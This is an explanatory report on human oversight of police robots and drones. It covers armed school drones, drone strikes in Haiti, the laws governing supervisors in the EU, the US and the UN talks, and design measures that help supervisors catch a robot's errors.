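Mistakes are likely in such an emergency. A plainclothes officer may have a gun in his hand, or a student may have just taken one from the attacker. In Baltimore County, trained reviewers needed between one and two minutes to cancel the alert about a bag of chips, longer than this company allows itself in total. The comparison is imperfect because a person raises the alarm at Deltona and the pilots look for the attacker themselves. Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes the team the company has to help with this. One person tracks the threat,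 another selects camera views and others talk to police and teachers. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, still sees "a high risk of unintended consequences".

It is also unclear who is in charge. The chief executive says his company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for an answer in an emergency. Since the drones exist only for emergencies, this exception could easily apply every time. A company pilot in another state would then decide whether to use force, without needing police approval.

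The company admits that the drones have never confronted a real school shooter, so the evidence so far consists of demonstrations against dummies. The drones also cannot break through doors. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported that schools in three states would have them this academic year, but Police1 says that officials at at least five participating schools said the system was not yet operational.

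After the Uvalde shooting in 2022, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a plan for school drones with electric shock weapons. Nine members of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

Armed drones have done far more harm in Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital and the setting is closer to war than to ordinary policing. Security forces, working with a private military company, began using small drones with explosives against the gangs in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations by January 21, 2026. Of the dead, 60 were reportedly not gang members, including 17 children. One drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang was handing out gifts to children, killing nine children aged 3 to 12.

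That is about 5% of the dead, but the true share could be higher because the figure depends on who decided which victims were gang members. The UN found that 16% of the people killed or injured in all Haitian security operations over a similar period were not gang members, according to RTVE's *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026). The UN figure includes ground and helicopter operations, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

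In the same article, Diego da Rin of the International Crisis Group says that the explosive drones were seen as the "last resort" against the gangs, whose strongholds were very hard to reach. He thinks the drones put the gangs on the defensive but recovered no territory and terrified almost three million people who live under gang control. Under the Basic Principles, however, killing must be the last resort against a particular person at a particular moment. The fact that Haitian officials had run out of other strategies does not show that each of the 1,243 people posed a threat to anyone when the drone arrived. Reuters says that by the end of the period the UN report covers, nobody appeared to have opened an investigation into whether the operations were legal.

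The strikes in Haiti count against the idea that human decisions are enough to keep remote force rare, because people appear to have chosen the targets. The strikes don't show what American police departments would do, since those departments face scrutiny from courts, elected councils and local journalists.

### Where the positions part

The four positions give these answers:

| | Software decides | Officer decides from a distance |
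|---|---|---|
| Heyns and Human Rights Watch | No | Outside their ban if human control is meaningful |
| Guariglia and the ACLU | No | No |
| Policing Project | Not during the moratorium | Not during the moratorium |
| San Francisco police, 2022 | Did not ask for it | Yes, to kill as a last resort when lives are at risk |

Error and speed matter most in the first column. If software misjudges threats and officers have time to decide, there is no good reason to let it use force. Better software would weaken the argument from error, but not the one from dignity. An emergency too fast for any pilot would weaken the argument from speed. Neither change would narrow the disagreement between San Francisco's police and the critics of remote force, because both sides already assume that a person decides.

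Part of the disagreement in the second column is about distance, and researchers could settle some of it. They could put officers through the same simulated encounters in person and through a robot's camera, then compare how soon they use force and how often they use it on someone harmless. If the remote officers waited longer and made fewer mistakes, Guariglia's point about the button would be much weaker. If they used force sooner, the comparison with snipers would be hard to defend.

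No experiment of this kind would settle the disagreement about trust. Someone could believe that Dallas was justified, that distance makes officers calmer and that San Francisco's conditions were sensible, and still oppose the policy because they expect the conditions to loosen. The SWAT figures support that expectation, as does a police manual in which "no weapons" became "no weapons without approval" for at least a few days. A supporter can point out that the manual changed back. Who is right depends more on the particular department and who can check it than on robots.

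A department could adopt a rule now that nobody may use force on a person merely to protect a robot. This rule is compatible with all four positions. The man with the hammer would still be guilty of damaging city property, and officers could arrest him for it later.

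## What does the law require of human supervisors?

Most laws on police robots regulate what the machine carries or records and let the police department define the supervisor's job. A city can ban guns on its robots, or require a warrant before they film someone's house, without making it easier for the officer in the control room to stop a robot in time. A law that governed the supervisor's job would specify who supervises, what information they have, when they get involved, how they can stop the machine, and who checks that the supervision works.

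### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to setting requirements for human supervisors. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems and places most of its duties on the companies that make them.

Paragraph 1 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even when someone misuses the system in a way the maker could reasonably have foreseen. An officer confirming face matches out of habit at the end of a shift seems to be an example of such misuse.

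Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build in safeguards, such as a speed limit, or specify what the user must do, such as assigning no more than two robots to each officer.

Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The maker must supply the system in such a way that supervisors can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behavior
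- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

The last ability is better than a plain stop button, because a robot that stops where it blocks a fire exit has not reached a safe state. But the Article sets no minimum warning time. A robot that gives its supervisor 2 seconds' warning could still hit someone, even with an excellent stop button. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee such a robot "effectively", but the maker could dispute this until a court or a technical standard settles what the word means.

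The Act usefully names automation bias, which no American rule on police robots appears to mention. Its remedy is weak, though, because knowing about the bias does not reliably prevent it. A maker might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training. A stricter regulator could use paragraph 1 to demand evidence that supervisors catch errors.

Paragraph 5 adds a check for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separation matters because it lets the second person catch the first person's mistakes. Suppose one officer wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches. A colleague with the same error rate who checks those 30 independently would let about 9 through, while one who simply follows the first officer's approval would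 let all 30 through.

Police may be exempt from this two-person check. The exemption covers law enforcement, border, migration and asylum uses, but only where EU or national law deems the check disproportionate. A shopping center could therefore need two people to confirm a match while the police outside needed only one. Other provisions bar police from using the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

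Article 26 requires police departments themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The officer watching five feeds during an urgent alert about a fight could reasonably say that he lacked the necessary support.

### Which police robots would count as high-risk?

The Act does not treat a machine as high-risk just because it is a robot or because police own it. The classification depends on what the AI is for, so Article 14 may apply to one function of a patrol robot and not to another:

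| Function | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | Yes. Police may do this live in public places only in a few serious situations, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. |
| Profiling people during an investigation | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from faces or voices | Yes |
| Ranking emergency calls, or recommending where to send a drone | Yes for ranking calls, and probably for the drone, since the Act covers software that dispatches emergency responders |
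| Reading license plates | Not by itself |
| Steering around pedestrians | Only if product-safety law brings it in |

The last row depends on a separate test for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Part of that test is whether product law requires an outside body to assess the machine, so a department can't assume that its robot qualifies. Article 14 would clearly govern the patrol robot's face matching, but it might therefore not govern the driving that injured the child.

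Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the listed uses, such as face identification, in August 2026, but the EU postponed it, largely because the technical standards were late. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The restrictions on live face identification have applied since February 2025.

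For most of the listed police uses, the maker will assess its own system before selling it, and an independent national authority can investigate afterwards. That authority will have to decide how much evidence about supervisors to require, and it could easily accept the manual alone.

### American drone pilots

In the United States, the nearest equivalent comes from aviation. The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require every flight to have a certified remote pilot who is responsible for it. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft and ensure that it would not unduly endanger anyone if control failed. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight to know where it is and what is near it. Nobody may act as pilot for more than one drone at a time.

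These rules specify who must supervise a flight, what that person must know, when they must supervise, and what power they must have. But the rules address collisions, so a pilot who flies safely while following the wrong car does not break them.

Police waivers also tend to relax the requirement to keep the drone in sight and the limit of one drone per pilot, both of which protect the pilot's attention. The FAA may grant a waiver only if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's conditions, so it could require evidence about pilot workload. Police can also fly under a separate authorization for government aircraft, which has its own conditions.

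In August 2025 the FAA proposed further rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the flights overall, and a "flight coordinator" would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. These jobs resemble those Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, and the same doubts about attention apply.

In 2018, Congress barred people from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA has authorized it. No comparable federal rule appears to exist for a robot on a sidewalk.

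### Ohio and Massachusetts

Ohio's House Bill 251, for example, covers both weapons and surveillance by police drones. Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026) reported in July that police would need a warrant for a drone search wherever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions. Since October 6, 2026, *Section 4561.63* of the Ohio Revised Code (2026) has also prohibited police from using a drone "armed with any lethal weapon". The ban does not mention pepper spray or electric shocks, and it does not cover robots on the ground.

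The warrant rule has broad exceptions. Before the final vote, Marcy (2026) told legislators in *H.B. 251 Bill Analysis* that they include emergencies, crime scenes, threat assessments before large events, and public areas where police reasonably suspect criminal activity. Police may also patrol without a warrant within 50 miles of a national border to prevent illegal entry. This area includes Cleveland, because the border with Canada runs through Lake Erie.

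The bill's record-keeping rules are the most relevant to supervisors. Departments must document every surveillance flight, including its duration, path and objective, and verify that the record is complete. Suppose a drone's software picks out the wrong car and the pilot follows it to someone's home. The flight record would show where the drone went and why police had launched it. The bill does not require the record to include what the software flagged, how long the pilot took to confirm it, or how many other drones he was supervising. According to Marcy, a defendant can obtain the information a drone gathered about him, but not information about its "operational capabilities and technical conduct", so he might never learn that the software made the first mistake.

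Massachusetts has considered a broader bill, H.5444, which covers ground robots as well as drones. House Speaker Ron Mariano's press release *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026) reports that the House passed it 155 to 1 on May 20. The bill would ban robots with weapons and the use of robots to harass or physically restrain people.

The bill has exemptions for police, so its ban on restraint may not settle the case of the robot that blocks an alley. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, says these cover bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat. Police would need a warrant where constitutional protections apply and would have to report periodically on how they use robots. People harmed by a violation could sue. None of the provisions Mondaq describes deals with how an officer supervises a robot.

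The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill before formal sessions ended on July 31. The bill's early September record in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed its May 21 referral to the Senate's budget committee as the last action. Massachusetts legislators can pass bills in informal sessions after July, but any member can usually block a bill there. The bill has therefore probably stalled, although a vote of 155 to 1 suggests its sponsors will try again.

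California's legislature passed a bill on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Mondaq, he thought it would restrict useful police work and limit when police could use robots to apply force.

### California's public vote

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get approval from an elected body for their "military equipment", which includes drones and ground robots, whether or not they carry weapons. The law led to San Francisco's vote on lethal robots.

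Before buying or using such equipment, a department must publish a policy and have the elected body approve it at a public meeting. The policy must cover the authorized uses, the rules for each use, the required officer training, the independent people or bodies that will check compliance, and how the public can complain. Every year, the department reports on how it used the equipment, complaints and any violations, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval.

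California's law sets no standard for supervision. A city could approve a policy that let one officer watch 40 robots, as long as it did so in public. But a council that wanted a limit of two robots per officer could write it into the policy and check the annual report for violations. This makes the law more useful than Ohio's for setting such limits, although neither law mentions a supervisor's ability to intervene.

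The law's definition refers to "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, which clearly includes a robot that an officer steers, but a department might argue that it excludes a patrol robot that steers itself. That exclusion would be strange, since the public has at least as much reason to want a say about a robot under less human control. The legislature could prevent it by adding a few words to the definition.

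### What the Pentagon requires

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define one appropriate level. In 2018 the US government told the UN talks that human judgment does not require manual control of a weapon, and that broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it can be enough. A commander who has made those decisions beforehand may therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody watches each attack. This is close to Wood's position.

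Although the standard is loose, some of its requirements would improve a police policy. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. The military must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

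Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, such as those that protect a base against a sudden missile attack. The exemption is understandable because a machine that reacts faster than a person may be the only defense, but the supervisors of these weapons also have the least time to intervene.

The directive binds only the Defense Department, so police could buy an identical armed robot without taking on any of these duties. It also does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a patrol robot, even on an Army base.

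### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On the night of September 4–5, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible new instrument. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding.

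In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines a description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. Sari points out that the parts can belong to a network. One sensor may find the target, another system may validate it and a third may attack, and these roles can change from moment to moment. Police supervisors could face a milder form of this problem if a plate reader, a drone and a patrol car shared an alert, because an officer who controlled only the drone would have little influence over the rest.

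The experts agreed that international law requires human control and judgment over these weapons. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes late changes, made by states including Russia and the United States, that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In practice, human control largely depends on these properties. Supervisors will struggle to judge when to stop a weapon if they cannot predict what it will do, as will investigators to find out who could have stopped it if there is no traceable record. The Straits Times adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

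The treaty's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to 21. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument and told them to recommend its legal form in 2028. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), more than 95 countries supported a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they settled on "develop".

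### Why a weapons treaty may not reach the police

Even a binding treaty might not apply to a police robot in Ohio. The convention (CCW) covers armed conflicts, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The new instrument will probably have the same limit. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, put the words "within the scope of the application of the CCW" in brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have yet to agree on. The September text narrowed its subject from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and so dropped human rights law, which governs police in peacetime.

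The definition also fits police robots poorly. It covers weapons whose attacks result in loss of life, so it would probably exclude a robot armed with pepper spray.

Police can already use some weapons that are banned in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. Many police forces also use expanding bullets, which an 1899 declaration prohibits in war between the states that signed it. A ban on autonomous weapons in war could similarly leave police free to use them.

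A treaty could still affect police indirectly by stopping companies from making the weapons, but that is less likely now that the September text no longer mentions design or development. A treaty might apply directly where gang violence becomes intense and organized enough to count as an armed conflict, as some lawyers would say it has in Haiti. For ordinary police work, national and local laws will matter more.

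### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the Massachusetts bill and the UN text, which are not law.

| Rule | Who supervises | With what information | When | Power to stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained people with authority | The system's limits and how to read its output | While it is in use | Override it or halt it safely | Usually the maker, then a national authority |
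| FAA drone rules | A certified pilot | The drone's position and surroundings | Throughout the flight | Must be able to direct it | The FAA |
| Ohio | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Courts, and the public through flight records |
| California | Left to the department's policy | Left to the policy | Left to the policy | Left to the policy | An elected body, every year |
| Defense Department | Commanders and operators | The weapon's status | Often before use | Clear procedures to switch it off | Senior officials, for most autonomous weapons |

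The EU, the FAA and the Pentagon have rules on the ability to intervene, but the Pentagon's does not apply to police and the FAA's covers only flying. No rule in the table sets a minimum time budget, and only the FAA's sets a maximum number of machines. That limit is one drone per pilot, and the FAA can waive it.

### Do these laws make bad tools look safe?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule the software, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement.

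His argument starts from the evidence that people supervise software badly. They follow its wrong advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. A policy that relies on them therefore offers much less protection than it appears to. But it still lets an agency answer every worry about a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The agency can then use a tool it could not otherwise have justified, and the official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

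Face recognition fits this argument. The rule that a match is only a lead made the software easier to defend, but it did not stop officers from arresting the people in The Washington Post's investigation on a match alone.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. California already requires a public vote, and Article 14 has a decent list of what supervisors should be able to do, but neither makes a department prove that its supervisors catch errors.

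The best reply is that an imperfect supervisor is better than none. Even one who misses most of a robot's mistakes prevents some injuries, and it would be perverse to abolish the job because he cannot prevent them all. Green's burden of proof could also keep a worse method in use while a city waits years for perfect evidence. Police don't have to prove that officers without robots are good at recognizing faces or spotting guns, and some evidence about a robot is hard to get before police use it on the street.

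This reply is right that the law should keep supervisors, but Green does not want to remove them. He objects to relying on them without evidence, and he seems right about that. Suppose an unsupervised patrol robot would injure 10 people a year, and the city will accept no more than 3. The vendor says that supervisors will prevent the other 7 injuries. The whole case for buying the robot then depends on that claim, but most of these laws do not require anyone to test it. If a trial showed that supervisors would prevent only 2 injuries, the city should still have someone watching, but it would also have to slow the robot down, keep it away from crowds or not buy it.

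## How can oversight of police robots be designed to work?

Before a city can prove that its supervisors prevent injuries, it has to give them a job that a person can do. There appear to be no published trials of oversight measures on police robots, so the evidence below comes from crash laboratories, airports, robotaxis and experiments on volunteers. The most dependable measures are generally those that work even when the supervisor isn't watching.

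### Limits set beforehand

Nobody has to supervise an action the robot cannot perform. A department can mark the permitted streets on the robot's map and cap its speed in the motor controller, where an ordinary software update cannot raise the limit. It can also buy a model with no weapon and no arm that could carry one. These limits solve the problem of a supervisor's veto coming too late, because they apply whether or not anyone is watching.

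Calvert describes such limits as "boxed autonomy", one of three ways of controlling autonomous weapons. The other two, "denied" and "supervised" autonomy, roughly correspond to having a person in the loop and on the loop. A patrol robot could combine all three. It would drive only within the limits set by its map, an officer would have to approve sending anyone to a suspect, and a supervisor would watch the rest.

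The right size for the box depends partly on how predictable the robot is. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* lists loitering, learned decision-making and swarming as features that can make a system less predictable and so call for more human control. Most patrol robots would have the first two, since they spend hours in the street and use software trained on examples to recognize people.

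Confining a robot to four streets makes it less useful, because it cannot follow a burglar into a fifth. The boundary also does not protect a child who is inside it.

### Slowing down near people

A slower robot gives everyone more time and does less harm if it hits someone. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured this harm at a Swiss test center by driving a mobility device into an adult dummy and into a child dummy the size of a 3-to-5-year-old. The device weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

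| Speed at impact | Serious head injury, child | Serious chest injury, child | Broken shin, adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Very low risk | No significant risk | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | Very low risk | No significant risk | 15% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14% | 32% (60 kg) or 51% (133 kg) | 33% |

The highest speed is almost exactly 3 m/s, the speed at which the patrol robot hit the child. At the robot's old limit of 1 m/s, the impact itself would have been unlikely to cause a serious head or chest injury.

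The laboratory had only one child dummy and one adult dummy, and Paez-Granados and Billard could not assess internal head injuries. Their simulations are more worrying than the crash tests. For children aged 3 to 12, the risk of a skull fracture reached 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s can reach that closing speed if the child is walking towards it. Falls were dangerous at every speed. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury. However, a dummy cannot regain its balance, so the tests do not show how often a slow robot would knock a real child over.

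In the simulations, a rubber covering also reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%. Making the robot lighter helped much less unless it weighed under about 20 kg. The robot that patrolled a Times Square subway station in 2023 weighed 400 pounds (about 180 kg), according to Governing.

The usual design slows the robot when its sensors detect people nearby. If the sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds to react and the robot brakes as hard as in the earlier example, it needs about 1.4 m to stop from 3 m/s and less than 0.3 m from 1 m/s. But this design does not slow the robot for people it fails to detect, and the patrol robot's software was slow to detect small children beside parked cars. The robot should therefore slow down near parked cars whether or not it detects anyone.

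A robot takes 11 minutes to complete a 2 km round at 3 m/s and 33 minutes at 1 m/s, so at the slower speed a department would need three robots to pass each shop as often as one did before. That was presumably why it wanted the faster speed.

### Stopping without making things worse

The robot should wait when nobody answers a request for approval, and it also needs a rule for what to do if it loses its radio link, because its supervisor can then no longer stop it. A common solution is a "heartbeat", a short message that the control room sends several times a second. If the messages stop arriving, the robot responds as it would to a stop command.

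Stopping to wait for human confirmation can go wrong, as it did for robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo said 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so a remote helper might not have been able to reach some cars.

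Emergency crews also had trouble reaching a person. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Even if that is accurate, "stop and wait" is a bad rule for a whole fleet if it blocks even a few fire engines.

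Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortened the queue because the cars asked people less often. Such a change is sensible if the people nearly always said yes but dangerous if they were catching mistakes, so a police department should find out which is true of its own reviewers before doing something similar.

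Adding a stop command can itself create a danger. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals in space robotics. One described a company that let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make the whole operation riskier. Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but a patrol robot would have the same defect if pressing a button could halt it on a tram track.

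When a police robot loses its link or a request goes unanswered, it should move out of the way before stopping. Before the first patrol, staff can mark places along the route where the robot blocks nothing, such as a recess beside a wall. The robot can then creep to the nearest one if its sensors show a clear path. If they don't, it should stop where it is and release its brakes when someone pulls a marked handle, so that a firefighter can push it aside. The department must also send someone to collect it. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

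Stopping the robot whenever its radio link drops reduces patrol time, because brief drops are very common. If every half-second gap caused a full stop, officers would soon ask the vendor to make the robot less sensitive. They would have less reason to ask if the robot slowed first and stopped only after a longer gap.

### Showing the evidence before the answer

Officers who see the software's conclusion first tend to accept it. An alert can instead start with the video and prompt the officer to say what the person is holding. The label "possible gun" and its confidence score appear only after the officer answers. Mitchell and colleagues call this "pre-commitment" and point out that it also records what the officer thought before seeing the software's answer.

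In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar devices on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who had to think before they could rely on the AI accepted fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who only received a suggestion with an explanation. They still accepted some, and they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A department that surveys its officers about which screen they prefer may therefore choose one that is less effective at helping them catch the AI's mistakes.

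The extra step takes perhaps ten seconds per alert. That short delay is worth accepting when the alternative is sending armed officers to a boy with a bag of chips. Once a reviewer cancels an alert, it must also disappear from every recipient's phone. The method is no use when a robot is about to hit someone, because the officer does not have ten seconds.

### Tasks, turns and practice

Supervisors need a task that involves the robot. The pilots in the earlier flight simulation missed failures because they had other work, so giving an officer paperwork to keep him awake would probably make matters worse. Instead, he could say what he expects the robot to meet on each new stretch of its route before approving that stretch. He would then have to look at the scene and think ahead, which people who only watch tend to stop doing. Nobody appears to have tested this with police, and the officer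 might still start approving stretches out of habit.

Short turns help supervisors with fatigue. Airport screeners who inspected X-ray images under a high workload did worse after only ten minutes, according to research described in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss center for security research. Screeners at one closely studied European airport change position about every 20 minutes, so such short turns are workable at an airport, though 20 minutes may not be right for watching a robot.

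Each change of supervisor also has a drawback, because the new supervisor does not know what has been happening. If the outgoing and incoming supervisors overlap for 2 minutes in every 20, the department needs 10% more staff time at the screen.

To counter the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying job without AI. For police this would mean walking the beat, perhaps one shift in five, so that supervisors remember how a nervous person behaves. Supervisors should also practice halting the robot and steering it out of trouble. The recommendation is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues give no measurements of how much practice is enough.

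### Planted failures

Airports have a well-tested way to check whether screeners are still paying attention. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. A screener who presses the button to report the threat learns at once that it was a test, and the system records every hit and miss. This measures performance and also makes screeners less likely to overlook threats, because they see them more often.

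The best evidence that the scores reflect screeners' ability to find real prohibited items comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The paper analyzed about 1.2 million planted images, which were shown to 728 screeners over four years and appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and screeners found these 79% of the time. Screeners with better scores on planted images were more likely to find the real items, with nearly 50% higher odds for each standard deviation in score.

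The scores overstated how well screeners found real items, because the planted images were easier to find. The average score rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognize the pictures.

Measuring a supervisor's ability reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues define reliability as the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests. If each shift included five planted failures as tests, an officer would need 20 shifts to reach 0.7 and 43 to reach 0.8.

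For a patrol robot, the software could briefly show the supervisor a recorded or simulated error, such as a turn towards a pedestrian. This creates two problems that airports mostly avoid when they test screeners with false images. A bag can wait while the screener responds, but the robot keeps moving while the supervisor watches the false video. It should therefore stand still during the test, or a second person should watch the real feed. The supervisor may also hesitate over a real error because he thinks it is a test, so his button should always stop the robot, and the screen should show only afterwards whether the error was real.

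Officers could also learn to press the button too readily, so the department has to count needless stops as well as misses. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and managers might use the results for other purposes. Officers would behave more honestly if the department responded to a bad week with a break or more training before considering discipline.

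### Enough supervisors, and a second stop

A limit on the number of robots per officer prevents the overload that the fan-out formula does not show. The department sets the limit from trials on busy nights, and the software enforces it. If too many robots need help at once, the others go to their safe places and wait. This is also the simplest protection against an event that affects the whole fleet.

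Staffing one supervisor's post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That requires 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave and illness. If each supervisor watches two robots, the city pays five salaries to run two machines. It might reasonably decide that five officers on foot are better value, and it should make that comparison before a vendor persuades it to assign ten robots to each supervisor.

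A second person with a separate stop button can catch errors the first one misses but, as with two officers confirming a face match, only if they check independently. If both watch the same frozen video, they miss the same errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit failed to notice problems as often as people working alone. Paying a second officer to sit beside the first is therefore a poor use of money.

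The second person should have a different view of the scene and a separate channel to the robot. An officer on foot nearby could carry a small radio transmitter that stops the robot directly, without going through the control room. A large red button on the robot would let bystanders stop it too. Some people would press it as a joke, and a thief might press it to disable the robot, but for an unarmed robot at a shopping center this is usually only a nuisance.

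### The Policing Project's model rules

The measures so far depend on a department choosing them, and most American departments have no policy on acceptable uses of drones and robots, as Guariglia told Governing. The Policing Project's *Accountability* sets out rules that legislators could impose instead. The main ones help at different times:

| Rule | What it requires | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
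| Independent testing | An outside body tests robots against physical safety standards; vendors supply data for their claims | Before an incident |
| Advance notice | The agency says where patrol robots will go and why, unless it documents strong reasons for secrecy | Before |
| Human decisions | People decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with the public; it may avoid obstacles by itself | Before and during |
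| Human conversation | Only a person who gives a name and agency may talk with someone through the robot | During |
| Automatic logs | The system records operators' commands | Afterwards |
| Outside audits | An official such as an inspector general checks compliance | Afterwards |
| Clawback | The vendor can disable or take back robots, or single features, that an agency misuses | Mostly afterwards |
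| Enforcement | Injured people can sue, or an independent body can provide a remedy | Afterwards |

The rule on human decisions would have prevented the software update that taught a robot to block people, because nobody at the department had decided that robots should do this. It would not have saved the child, because the error was in obstacle avoidance, which the rule allows without approval. Independent testing is more useful in that case, since a tester who rolled a child-sized dummy out from between two parked cars might have found the weakness before the robot went out.

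Operators must have a "reasonable degree of control", a loose standard that the Policing Project concedes courts have probably not yet defined. It suggests that courts look to research on how people work with robots. They would find many reasons there to ask about delays and workload, but no agreed number of robots per officer.

Although logs and audits cannot stop a robot, they can prevent the next injury if someone reads them and can act on the findings. An inspector general who had received the two near-miss reports directly could have asked the commander why staffing had not changed.

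Clawback is the most unusual rule and the hardest to get right. It gives a legislature some power over a police department that ignores the law, because the vendor can remotely disable the department's robots. But the vendor would have to act against its own customer, and Skydio's chief executive has said it isn't a company's place to tell customers what to do. Hackers could also target the remote switch. It would be safer if the vendor could act only on an order from a court or an auditor, and if the switch took effect once the robot was back in its dock.

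### Testing supervisors before the robot goes out

A supervisor prevents harm only if he notices the error, understands it and acts in time. The chance that he does all of this is:

P(prevents harm) = P(notices) × P(understands, given that he notices) × P(acts in time, given both)

Suppose the supervisor notices 90% of the robot's errors, understands 80% of those he notices, and stops the robot in time in 70% of the cases he understands. He then prevents about half of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). The steps need not be independent for this calculation to hold, because each percentage applies only to the cases that got through the previous step.

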